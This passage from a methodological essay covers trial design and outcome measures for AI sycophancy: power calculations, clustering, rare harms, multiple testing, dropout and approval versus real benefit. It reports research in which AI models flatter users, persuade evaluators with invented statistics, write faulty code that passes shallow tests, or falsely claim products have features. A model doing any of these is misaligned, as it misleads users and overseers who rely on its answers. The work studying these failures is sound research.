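A trial that is too small can give some participants worse advice and still leave researchers unsure whether the protocol helped. To choose a size in advance, they need to decide on the smallest effect they want to detect, the false-positive rate $\alpha$ (how often they would report an effect if the protocol did nothing) and the power (how often they would detect the effect if it were real). Researchers conventionally set $\alpha$ at 0.05 and power at 80%.

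The standardized effect $d$ is the difference between the arms' means divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much individual scores vary. In the invented example where the protocol raises willingness to apologize from 4.2 to 4.6, if the standard deviation is 2 points, then $d = 0.4/2 = 0.2$.

With $n$ people per arm, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, researchers report an effect only if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all trials would miss it. For 80% of trials to detect it, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $d\sigma = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

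$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392 \text{ people per arm},$$

where $1-\beta$ is the power and each $z$ is a cut-off on the normal curve. At the threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues set for new causal claims, 1.960 becomes 2.807 and the answer rises to about 666.

These are the sizes for the invented comparisons from the earlier example, all with 80% power:

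| Comparator | Gain in points | $d$ | People per arm at 0.05 | People per arm at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old release | 0.4 | 0.20 | 392 | 666 |
| A copy with neutral training | 0.3 | 0.15 | 698 | 1,183 |
| The old release with a candid prompt | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6,279 | 10,650 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. A developer could afford to show that the new model beats the old release, but would need 16 times as many people to show that it beats a system prompt, because that effect is a quarter as large.

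Whether the stricter threshold is worth 70% more participants depends on how often protocols work. If researchers test 1,000 protocols, of which 100 work, they will detect 80 of these with 80% power. At a threshold of 0.05, they will also report effects for 45 of the 900 protocols that don't work, so 36% of the reported successes will be false. At 0.005, about 5% will be false. But if half of the protocols worked, only 6% of the successes would be false even at 0.05. Kelly and colleagues allow a looser threshold for preregistered trials with over 1,000 people per arm. This is odd, because a large sample doesn't lower the false-positive rate, and these trials can most easily meet the stricter threshold.

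Many trials are much smaller. Only three of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants. The median was 110, which, split into two arms, gives about 18% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find, which is called the winner's curse. With 55 people per arm, an estimate has to reach 0.37 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so if the true effect is 0.2, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.8 times too large. Most of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed compared AI with no AI, where larger effects are plausible.

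When there are no earlier results to go on, Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which they consider conservative. That looks optimistic for a sycophancy protocol. Cheng and colleagues found a 0.49-point effect when they compared flattery with blame. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, assuming arms of equal size and a simple difference in means, so even that contrast produced an effect of only about 0.26 standard deviations.

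Asking people how willing they are to apologize both before and after the chat can reduce the number of people a study needs. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at $r$, adjusting for them multiplies the required number by $1 - r^2$. For example, a hypothetical correlation of 0.6 would reduce the requirement from 392 people per arm to 251.

### Many conversations from the same people

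Researchers can't replace 392 people with 39 people who hold ten conversations each. Someone who readily apologizes after one quarrel will probably do so after the next, so their second conversation adds less information than a new person's first. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. With $m$ conversations per person, the required number of conversations grows by the design effect:

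$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7.$$

At the illustrative correlation of 0.3, ten conversations from one person carry as much information as $10/3.7 \approx 2.7$ independent ones. With ten conversations each, the trial would need about 145 people per arm (1,450 conversations), which may be easier than recruiting 392. However many conversations each person had, the trial would need at least about 118 people per arm ($392 \times 0.3$).

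This penalty applies when each person stays in one arm. In a crossover trial, where each person has half of their conversations with each model, the design effect falls to $1-\rho$, or 0.7, assuming no carry-over and the same effect on everyone.

Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for this could more than triple standard errors.

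Clustering can be a far worse problem in interaction logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people keep chatting after a model refuses a request, by comparing near-identical requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In one set of 29,936 conversations with GPT-3.5, refusals appeared to make people 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. The result looked significant until Kireyev accounted for clustering, since the conversations came from only 10,130 users. The standard error then grew 6.55-fold, and the confidence interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2 points. That implies a design effect of about 43, although the average user had only three conversations. If everyone had the same number of conversations, as the formula above assumes, the design effect could not exceed three, so a few heavy users probably dominated the estimate.

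Turns within a conversation aren't independent either. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for links between turn-by-turn measures and labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations. Of the 65 links that looked significant when all turns were treated as independent, 30 were no longer significant after correcting for dependence. This share may not be typical, because the conversations came from only four people. On three public sets of dialogues, it was between 0% and 5.3%.

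The simplest remedy is to average each person's scores into one number and use the number of people as the sample size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends this kind of averaging to beginners because it prevents them from mistaking a million correlated observations for a million independent ones.

### Rare harms

Some harms are serious but too rare to show up in a trial of ordinary size. Take a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,300, a realistic rate for the severe cases that researchers find in interaction logs. To detect a protocol that halves it, researchers need

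$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 61{,}000$$

independent conversations per arm, where $p_1 = 1/1300$ and $p_2 = 1/2600$. They would expect about 47 harmful conversations in one arm and 24 in the other, and nearly all the information comes from these 71 cases. If each person contributed ten conversations with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the requirement would rise to about 226,000 per arm.

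*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice with 992 people and 4,960 conversations. If one in 1,300 conversations were harmful, the trial would contain about four harmful conversations.

Researchers could recruit people for whom the harm is more common. If it occurred in one in 100 of their conversations, detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 4,700 independent conversations per arm. The result would apply to that group, and researchers would need to monitor participants more closely for distress.

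Another option, which needs no participants, is to estimate how often the model produces a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling. Researchers draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, then weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The method needed 5% of the samples that ordinary sampling requires, and it also works for sycophancy. It measures replies to a given prompt, so it can't show how often real users write that prompt or how the replies affect them.

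When a trial finds no harmful cases, researchers can calculate an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. A thousand conversations without a harmful case rule out rates above about 1 in 333, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,300 takes about 3,900. *SignalCount* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to searches of large document collections, notes that if the rate were 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no cases only about once in 23,000 tries.

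The upper limit also depends on how well the researchers looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were and how long the study followed patients. If an automatic grader misses half the harmful conversations, the upper limit doubles to $6/n$.

### Several outcomes and several protocols

A trial with one primary outcome can test it at the full 0.05 threshold, but secondary outcomes need a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but makes real effects hard to detect. Controlling the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects, is less strict (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026).

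The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Researchers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compare the $k$th with $0.05 \times k/m$. They find the largest p-value that is within its limit, then report that outcome and all those above it. Here are five invented results:

| Outcome | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of being right | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
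| Trust in the assistant | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Plans to ask a friend | 0.021 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Mood | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Satisfaction | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

With no correction, the researchers would also have reported an effect on mood. With Bonferroni, they would have reported only certainty.

The sample-size calculation needs to include the correction for testing several outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues simulated 5,000 studies with a Benjamini–Hochberg threshold and planned for 380 people in each of three conditions, to have at least 90% power for an effect of 0.30. By the formula above, a single test with 90% power for that effect needs 234 people per condition at a threshold of 0.05 and 372 at 0.005. Their correction therefore raised the required sample size about as much as the stricter threshold would have.

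Comparing many versions of a protocol raises the same issue, because $K$ versions form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested all 36 pairs in a published ranking of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction, even though the benchmark had 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only average scores, and comparing the models question by question might have found more significant differences. A developer with four candidate protocols can keep more statistical power by comparing each only with the current model, which takes four tests instead of ten.

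### Showing that a safer model is not less helpful

Developers often want to claim that a protocol reduces sycophancy without making the model less helpful. A non-significant difference in helpfulness doesn't support this claim, since a small enough trial would find no significant difference between almost any two models. The developer instead needs a non-inferiority test, which involves declaring a margin, the largest loss of helpfulness it would accept, and then showing that the confidence interval excludes any greater loss.

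Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations and the two models are equally helpful. With a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the trial needs $2(1.645+0.842)^2/0.2^2 \approx 309$ people per arm. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises this to about 1,240. If the protocol instead reduces helpfulness by 0.05 standard deviations, the gap between the true difference and the original margin shrinks to 0.15, and the trial needs about 550 people per arm.

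Developers rarely declare such margins. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to use less computing power, was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh's tables give sample sizes that are too small for showing equivalence, which requires ruling out a meaningful difference in either direction. When the true difference is zero, these sample sizes give 60% power, not the stated 80%, because the estimate can be either too high or too low to show equivalence. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more test questions. Singh's formula is correct for a one-sided non-inferiority claim.

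A badly run trial makes non-inferiority easier to show, because participants who use outside chatbots can make a real loss of helpfulness look smaller, as they can with a real benefit. Researchers should therefore also check the result among participants who followed the rules, although that comparison has its own biases.

The full claim also requires two tests to succeed, one for less sycophancy and one for equal helpfulness. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, both will succeed only 64% of the time. Planning each for 90% power raises this to 81% but increases the number needed to detect an effect of 0.2 from 392 to 525 per arm.

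### When the average hides harm

Similar averages can hide large changes in both directions. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on mathematics problems, but switching from one to the other turned 9.1% of answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. A protocol could likewise help most people and harm a minority.

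Suppose a candid assistant raises willingness to apologize by 0.6 points among 80% of people. The other 20% already blame themselves too readily, and the assistant lowers their wellbeing by 0.4 points on a similar scale. If the first group's wellbeing also rose by 0.6 points, researchers who measured only wellbeing would find an average gain of 0.4 points.

Testing each group separately is a poor way to find this out, since an effect can be significant only in the larger group simply because that group has more people. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the subgroups in advance and test the interaction, which is the difference between the effects in the two groups. They warn that this takes about four times the usual sample. With two equal groups, each effect is estimated from half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other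 doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people.

The interaction in the invented example is larger, at one point. With a standard deviation of 2 points, 392 people per arm would give 80% power to detect it. But each arm would contain only about 78 people from the vulnerable group, giving 24% power to show that the protocol harmed them. The trial would probably show that the effect differs between the groups, but not whether anyone was worse off. For 80% power to detect that harm, each arm would need 392 vulnerable people, so researchers would have to recruit them specifically or enrol nearly 2,000 people per arm.

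### People who drop out

If researchers expect a fifth of participants to leave, they can recruit 490 people per arm to finish with 392. This restores the precision but not the balance between the arms. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which the treatment group stopped using AI assistants and the control group took a one-day break from them. Of the 625 people randomized, 500 finished (85.9% of the treatment group and 74.3% of the control group). The main analysis assumed that the recorded data could account for who left, an assumption that researchers can't fully check.

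Lee bounds offer a more cautious check. Researchers work out how many extra people stayed in the arm with better retention, here 13.5% of those who finished. They calculate the effect twice, once after removing that share from the top of the arm's scores and once after removing it from the bottom instead. Apart from sampling error, the true effect for people who would have stayed in either arm should lie between the two results, provided that no one would have stayed only in the arm with worse retention. With normally distributed scores, removing 13.5% from one end shifts the mean by about 0.25 standard deviations, which is more than the effect of 0.2 that a trial with 392 people per arm could detect.

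Results can pass this check when fewer people drop out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after treatment began. The rates differed between conditions in two of the four studies, but the AI's advantage stayed positive under Lee bounds. Long trials can also keep most of their participants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,820 of the 1,996 people who began treatment were still taking part in the fourth week, and dropout did not differ between arms. Participants were allowed to miss one session a week, and a sycophancy trial could allow the same.

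## Which outcome measures show that people are better served?

A large trial gives a precise estimate of whatever its outcome measure records, which may not be a benefit to anyone. In the sycophancy trial, researchers could collect a star rating at the end of the chat, or wait a year and ask whether the two people are still on speaking terms. These are the main options, running roughly from the cheapest to the slowest:

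| Measure | In the sycophancy trial | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Stars or a thumbs-up for the reply | Errors the person didn't notice, and the appeal of flattery |
| Choice between responses | Which of two replies the person prefers | The same, and whether either reply was any good |
| Continued use | Whether the person returns next week | Why they returned |
| Correctness | Whether the reply's factual claims are true | Whether the person used them, and anything without an agreed answer |
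| Quality of decisions | Whether the person chose well, given what they knew | Choices for which nobody has a standard |
| Later behaviour | Whether the person apologized | Whether they owed an apology |
| Judgement in hindsight | Whether they are glad, months later, of what they did | How the alternative would have turned out |

Ratings, choices and continued use all measure approval. They are convenient because companies can collect them from millions of people, but they may not track whether people benefit. People may approve of a wrong answer because they don't notice the error, or like an answer that agrees with them even when it does them no good. More time or better information could help people notice errors, but they might still prefer answers that agree with them.

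### Approving wrong answers

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $c$, and people approve correct answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$. The overall approval rate is

$$A = ct + (1-c)f.$$

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right ($c = 0.5$), and people approve 70% of the right answers ($t = 0.7$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.4$). They then approve 55% of all answers. A new model could raise this to 65% by getting 83% of its answers right. It could also reach 65% with no gain in correctness, if its wrong answers became persuasive enough that people approved 60% of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

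*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to separate the two. The study compared the output of two models before and after RLHF. Each had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. For question answering, 35 people recruited on Upwork, a freelance site, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

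The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The other learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of question and argument.

| | Questions, Arena votes | Questions, task-specific verdicts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
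| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the last row only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

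The result is not due to lazy or unusually gullible evaluators. In question answering, people used the full three minutes with both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors with the trained model, depending on the task and reward. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and sometimes backed them with invented statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that still passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried.

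The programming result is partly due to the study's design. The researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. They had noticed in a pilot that evaluators relied on simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones. This stand-in agreed with human verdicts about as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but few developers would choose it. The result with Arena votes is more worrying, because developers used such votes to train and advertise models. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

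Three minutes is also very little time to read a passage of several thousand words. The experiment shows what happens when people give approval in a hurry, and careful readers might have been harder to mislead. But people who rate chatbots in ordinary use are usually in a hurry too.

### Approving agreeable answers

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a later study of a newer model, found that accuracy can even lower approval of an assistant. It tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different system prompts and with none. An "objective" prompt told the model to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two asked for mild or strong sycophancy. All four versions scored 53% to 54% on general-knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version finished with 81.9% correct, the version without a prompt with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic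 version with 8.7%.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective assistant scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective assistant also scored lower on satisfaction than every other version, and lower on trust than the version without a prompt. Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the version without a prompt, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on benchmarks.

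The accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks, and the prompts changed the assistant's tone as well as how readily it disagreed, so these results don't prove that people prefer falsehoods. Candour also had no clear benefit in a companion study, in which 198 people revised two emails after feedback from one of the assistants and an automatic grader scored the results from 0 to 5. Feedback raised scores by about 0.3 points on average. The adjusted difference between the objective assistant and the one without a prompt was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. This is enough to conclude that the objective assistant was not much worse at helping with emails, but not that it was better.

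Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured approval and possible harm in the same people. The 800-person live chat was the last of three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where readers had judged the person who wrote the post to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or sided with the forum. These are the effects of sycophancy on seven-point scales:

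| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The advantage of the imagined conflicts is that readers had agreed the person was at fault, so a participant who came away feeling more in the right was probably judging worse. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants may have been right to refuse an apology, and flattery would have done them no harm. But the live chats concerned real relationships, and the effects there were smaller, which suggests that the imagined cases overstate the effect in real conflicts.

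In the live chats, participants rated the sycophantic model higher on quality (by 0.46 points), likelihood of returning to it (0.61), trust in its competence (0.43) and trust in its integrity (0.45). A developer using any of these measures would have picked the sycophantic model.

People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it shifted their judgements about as much. A warm style made no significant difference to those judgements. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the sycophantic model as "fair" or "honest".

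### Objections to the evidence on sycophancy

People don't always do what they say they will, so the fall in willingness to repair might not mean fewer apologies. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by asking participants to write to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. This measure is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but the analysis was exploratory, and it is much easier to apologize in a letter written for researchers than in one that the other person will read.

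Each participant also had only one session, and the effect might fade by the next morning or grow with repeated use. Two of the researchers have since helped run the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

The experiments also had no neutral arm, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. This reason is fair, but the lack of a neutral arm leaves open whether a little flattery does a little harm or none. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt that the negative view of sycophancy is complete, and are testing how people respond to different amounts of it.

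In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) questioned the standard of comparison used by Cheng and colleagues. Before running their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Those people were mostly strangers online. People also flatter one another in real social life, Meng pointed out, so a friend might well have taken the user's side.

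In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their baseline was people with no stake in the conflict, because many users expect an AI to be neutral, and they got similar results with crowdworkers' judgements. They left open whether close friends would differ more or less from AI.

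Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but not the experimental results, which came from comparing two kinds of advice and don't depend on a human standard. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic and less usable, which would discourage people from using it. That warning matters more to a developer, because a protocol can't help people who have stopped using the product. A sycophancy trial should therefore still measure approval as a secondary outcome, to show whether people would tolerate the better advice.

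### Approval in live products

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 had passed its tests. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results looked good in the company's standard tests and in a small A/B test, where OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users who had liked the model.

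The release finished on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test may have measured approval accurately, but random assignment only makes the comparison fair and doesn't show that approval is the right outcome to measure. Thumbs ratings had also helped train the model, so the test shared their weaknesses. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change in the update may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward it.

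OpenAI judged the update by how the model behaved and published no measure of its effect on users, so the case is weak evidence about the size of the harm. It does show that a model can get good approval figures despite a fault its developer considers serious. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over testers' concerns even when an A/B test looks good. The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how reliable testers' hunches are, and companies rarely publish the cases where those hunches were wrong.

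*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of training on approval, run at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict which would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted Love. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per arm, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more Love reactions than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

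People attach a heart to only about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Hearts leave almost everyone's opinion unrecorded. They come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and people often use them to say goodbye.

Both trained versions scored lower for helpfulness and safety on Han and colleagues' own reward models, although the paper describes the 28% gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The loss of helpfulness grew with the weight on Love. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model learned to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", which fits with users often sending a heart when they leave. The reward model for Love also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because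 users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they were correlated with continued use. People whose share of Love reactions on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The analysis adjusted for first-day use, but the correlation could still arise because enthusiastic people both send more Love reactions and come back more. Continued use is also a doubtful sign of benefit in personal advice, because someone who has settled a quarrel with their sister has less reason to return than someone whose chatbot keeps agreeing that the sister is at fault.

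### Asking again when the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, after people have seen what came of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this could help. Let $U$ be how well things turn out for a person, which depends on the state of the world $s$ and on their state of mind $z$ after the conversation, since $z$ affects what they do next. A rating given straight away reflects the person's own forecast, while a rating in hindsight reflects the world as it is:

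$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}\,[U(s,z)].$$

Here $b$ is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is a forecast made without seeing the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value by changing $b$, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. Making the television look better than it is can't raise the hindsight value, and will lower it if it leads the person to buy the wrong television.

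Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that could see three products' features, which were hidden from the customer. They scored the customer's true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed their requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8. They trained one assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out.

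When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and the assistant said that two of the televisions had 8K screens when none did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant said that no television met the requirement. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings also did better on benchmarks of truthfulness and sycophancy, although its training had covered only shopping.

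In these training experiments, a language model played the customers and gave the ratings. Liang and colleagues also report an online study in which real participants were better off and more satisfied with the hindsight-trained assistant. But shopping is an easy case because researchers can look up whether a television has an 8K screen. To simulate the outcome of a quarrel between sisters, they would have to predict how one sister would respond to an apology, knowing only the other's side.

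A trial could instead ask real participants several months later whether they regret what they did. Luck would affect individual answers, but random assignment would balance it between the arms on average. Self-justification is harder to deal with. If flattery convinces someone that they were right to break off contact, they may still believe it months later and report no regret. They will never see how a reconciliation would have gone. People can correct a belief in hindsight when events contradict it, but many beliefs about who was to blame are never tested that way.

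Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment to measure how much knowing the right answer reduces people's preference for AI responses that agree with them. In the study, 800 US adults will answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's response to 30 of them. The experiment randomizes whether each response is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. Half of the participants will learn the right answer before they rate the response, and the other half will learn it afterwards.

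If learning the truth makes people stop giving high ratings to wrong answers that agree with them, their earlier approval was misleading because they lacked information, and developers could improve their data by collecting ratings later. If people still prefer agreement after learning that they and the AI were both wrong, they like agreement itself, and waiting won't help. Half of the participants answer questions on English usage and mathematics, and the other half answer questions about political and social misperceptions, so the researchers could also see whether this preference depends on the topic. But every question has a right answer, so the experiment can't show what people want from advice about a quarrel.

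### Testing the measure

Researchers often use questionnaires to measure things less definite than a purchase. They then need evidence of construct validity, meaning that the questionnaire measures the quality it is meant to measure. The name of that quality can also be ambiguous. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have used "sycophancy" for behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim, praising someone too much and withholding criticism.

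A study's result can depend on which behaviour it measures. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the mildly and strongly sycophantic assistants both validated users in 94.3% of their replies. But the strongly sycophantic one accepted users' assumptions more often (72% against 59%) and was more likely to tell both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault (63% against 41%). A study that measured only validation would have found no difference between the two assistants. A protocol could also remove compliments from an assistant's replies without making it any less likely to take the user's side.

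*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers build and test a questionnaire from scratch. The researchers collected 1,429 statements from 79 existing questionnaires and reduced them to 274 by rewording and removing duplicates. Seven experts then rated how relevant each statement was to perceived value alignment, which left 106. The researchers recruited 673 people, showed each of them one of six scenarios, such as a household robot or a travel chatbot, and asked how much they agreed with the statements. Of these, 601 passed the checks and completed the questionnaire. The researchers then removed careless responses and analyzed the remaining 518.

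Hegemann and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Two common statistical rules suggested six or eight groups, but the researchers kept two because the further ones added little. One group is about whether the system seems to understand the user, and the other is about whether its actions match what the user wants. Responses from a new sample of 259 people supported these two groups and led the researchers to drop two more statements, leaving 13.

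A useful questionnaire first has to be consistent. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, rises with the number of statements $k$ and with the average correlation $\bar r$ between them. For standardized answers,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

The five statements about actions had an alpha of 0.905, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.66 between statements. The eight about understanding had an alpha of 0.890. Both values are high, which means people answered each set consistently, but their answers could still reflect something else, such as how much they like the system.

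Hegemann and colleagues therefore compared the scores with other questionnaires. The scores rose with trust in the system (correlations of about 0.6), fell with how creepy people found it (about −0.5), and were largely unrelated to a person's general interest in technology. They also ran a known-groups test, in which 658 people saw examples that differed in a known way. One travel chatbot planned a trip to London in England as requested, while another chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The total score was 0.83 standard deviations higher for the better chatbot, and 0.64 standard deviations higher for a careful self-driving car than for a risky one.

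The questionnaire's two groups of statements are hard to interpret because all five statements about actions are negative ("I reject this system's preferred action") and all eight about understanding are positive. Some people agree with almost anything and others hesitate to criticize, so statements can fall into two groups because of their wording. The travel example gives some reason to suspect this. A chatbot that books the wrong London has plainly misunderstood the user, but the score for understanding differed by only 0.45 standard deviations, less than half the difference in the score for actions (0.96).

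For a sycophancy trial, the more serious problem is that the known-groups test used failures that everyone would dislike. A flattering assistant might score very well on the scale's statement that the system "can put itself in my shoes". Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to raise its score might learn to appear understanding without being so, and recommend combining the scale with measures that don't depend on users' impressions.

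Instead of showing people examples, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had them work with systems of known quality. In one of their studies, 182 people corrected factual errors in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, using each for three articles:

- "Focused" helped find the errors and did nothing else.
- "Augmented" also supplied sources for the corrections.
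- "Conflicted" helped with the errors but also simplified the text, which the user didn't want.
- "Failed" didn't help with the facts and implied that it could correct spelling.

The researchers built the last two to work against the user's goal, so they know which scores should be lower. "Conflicted" is the harder test because a user might be pleased with the corrections and overlook the damage to the text.

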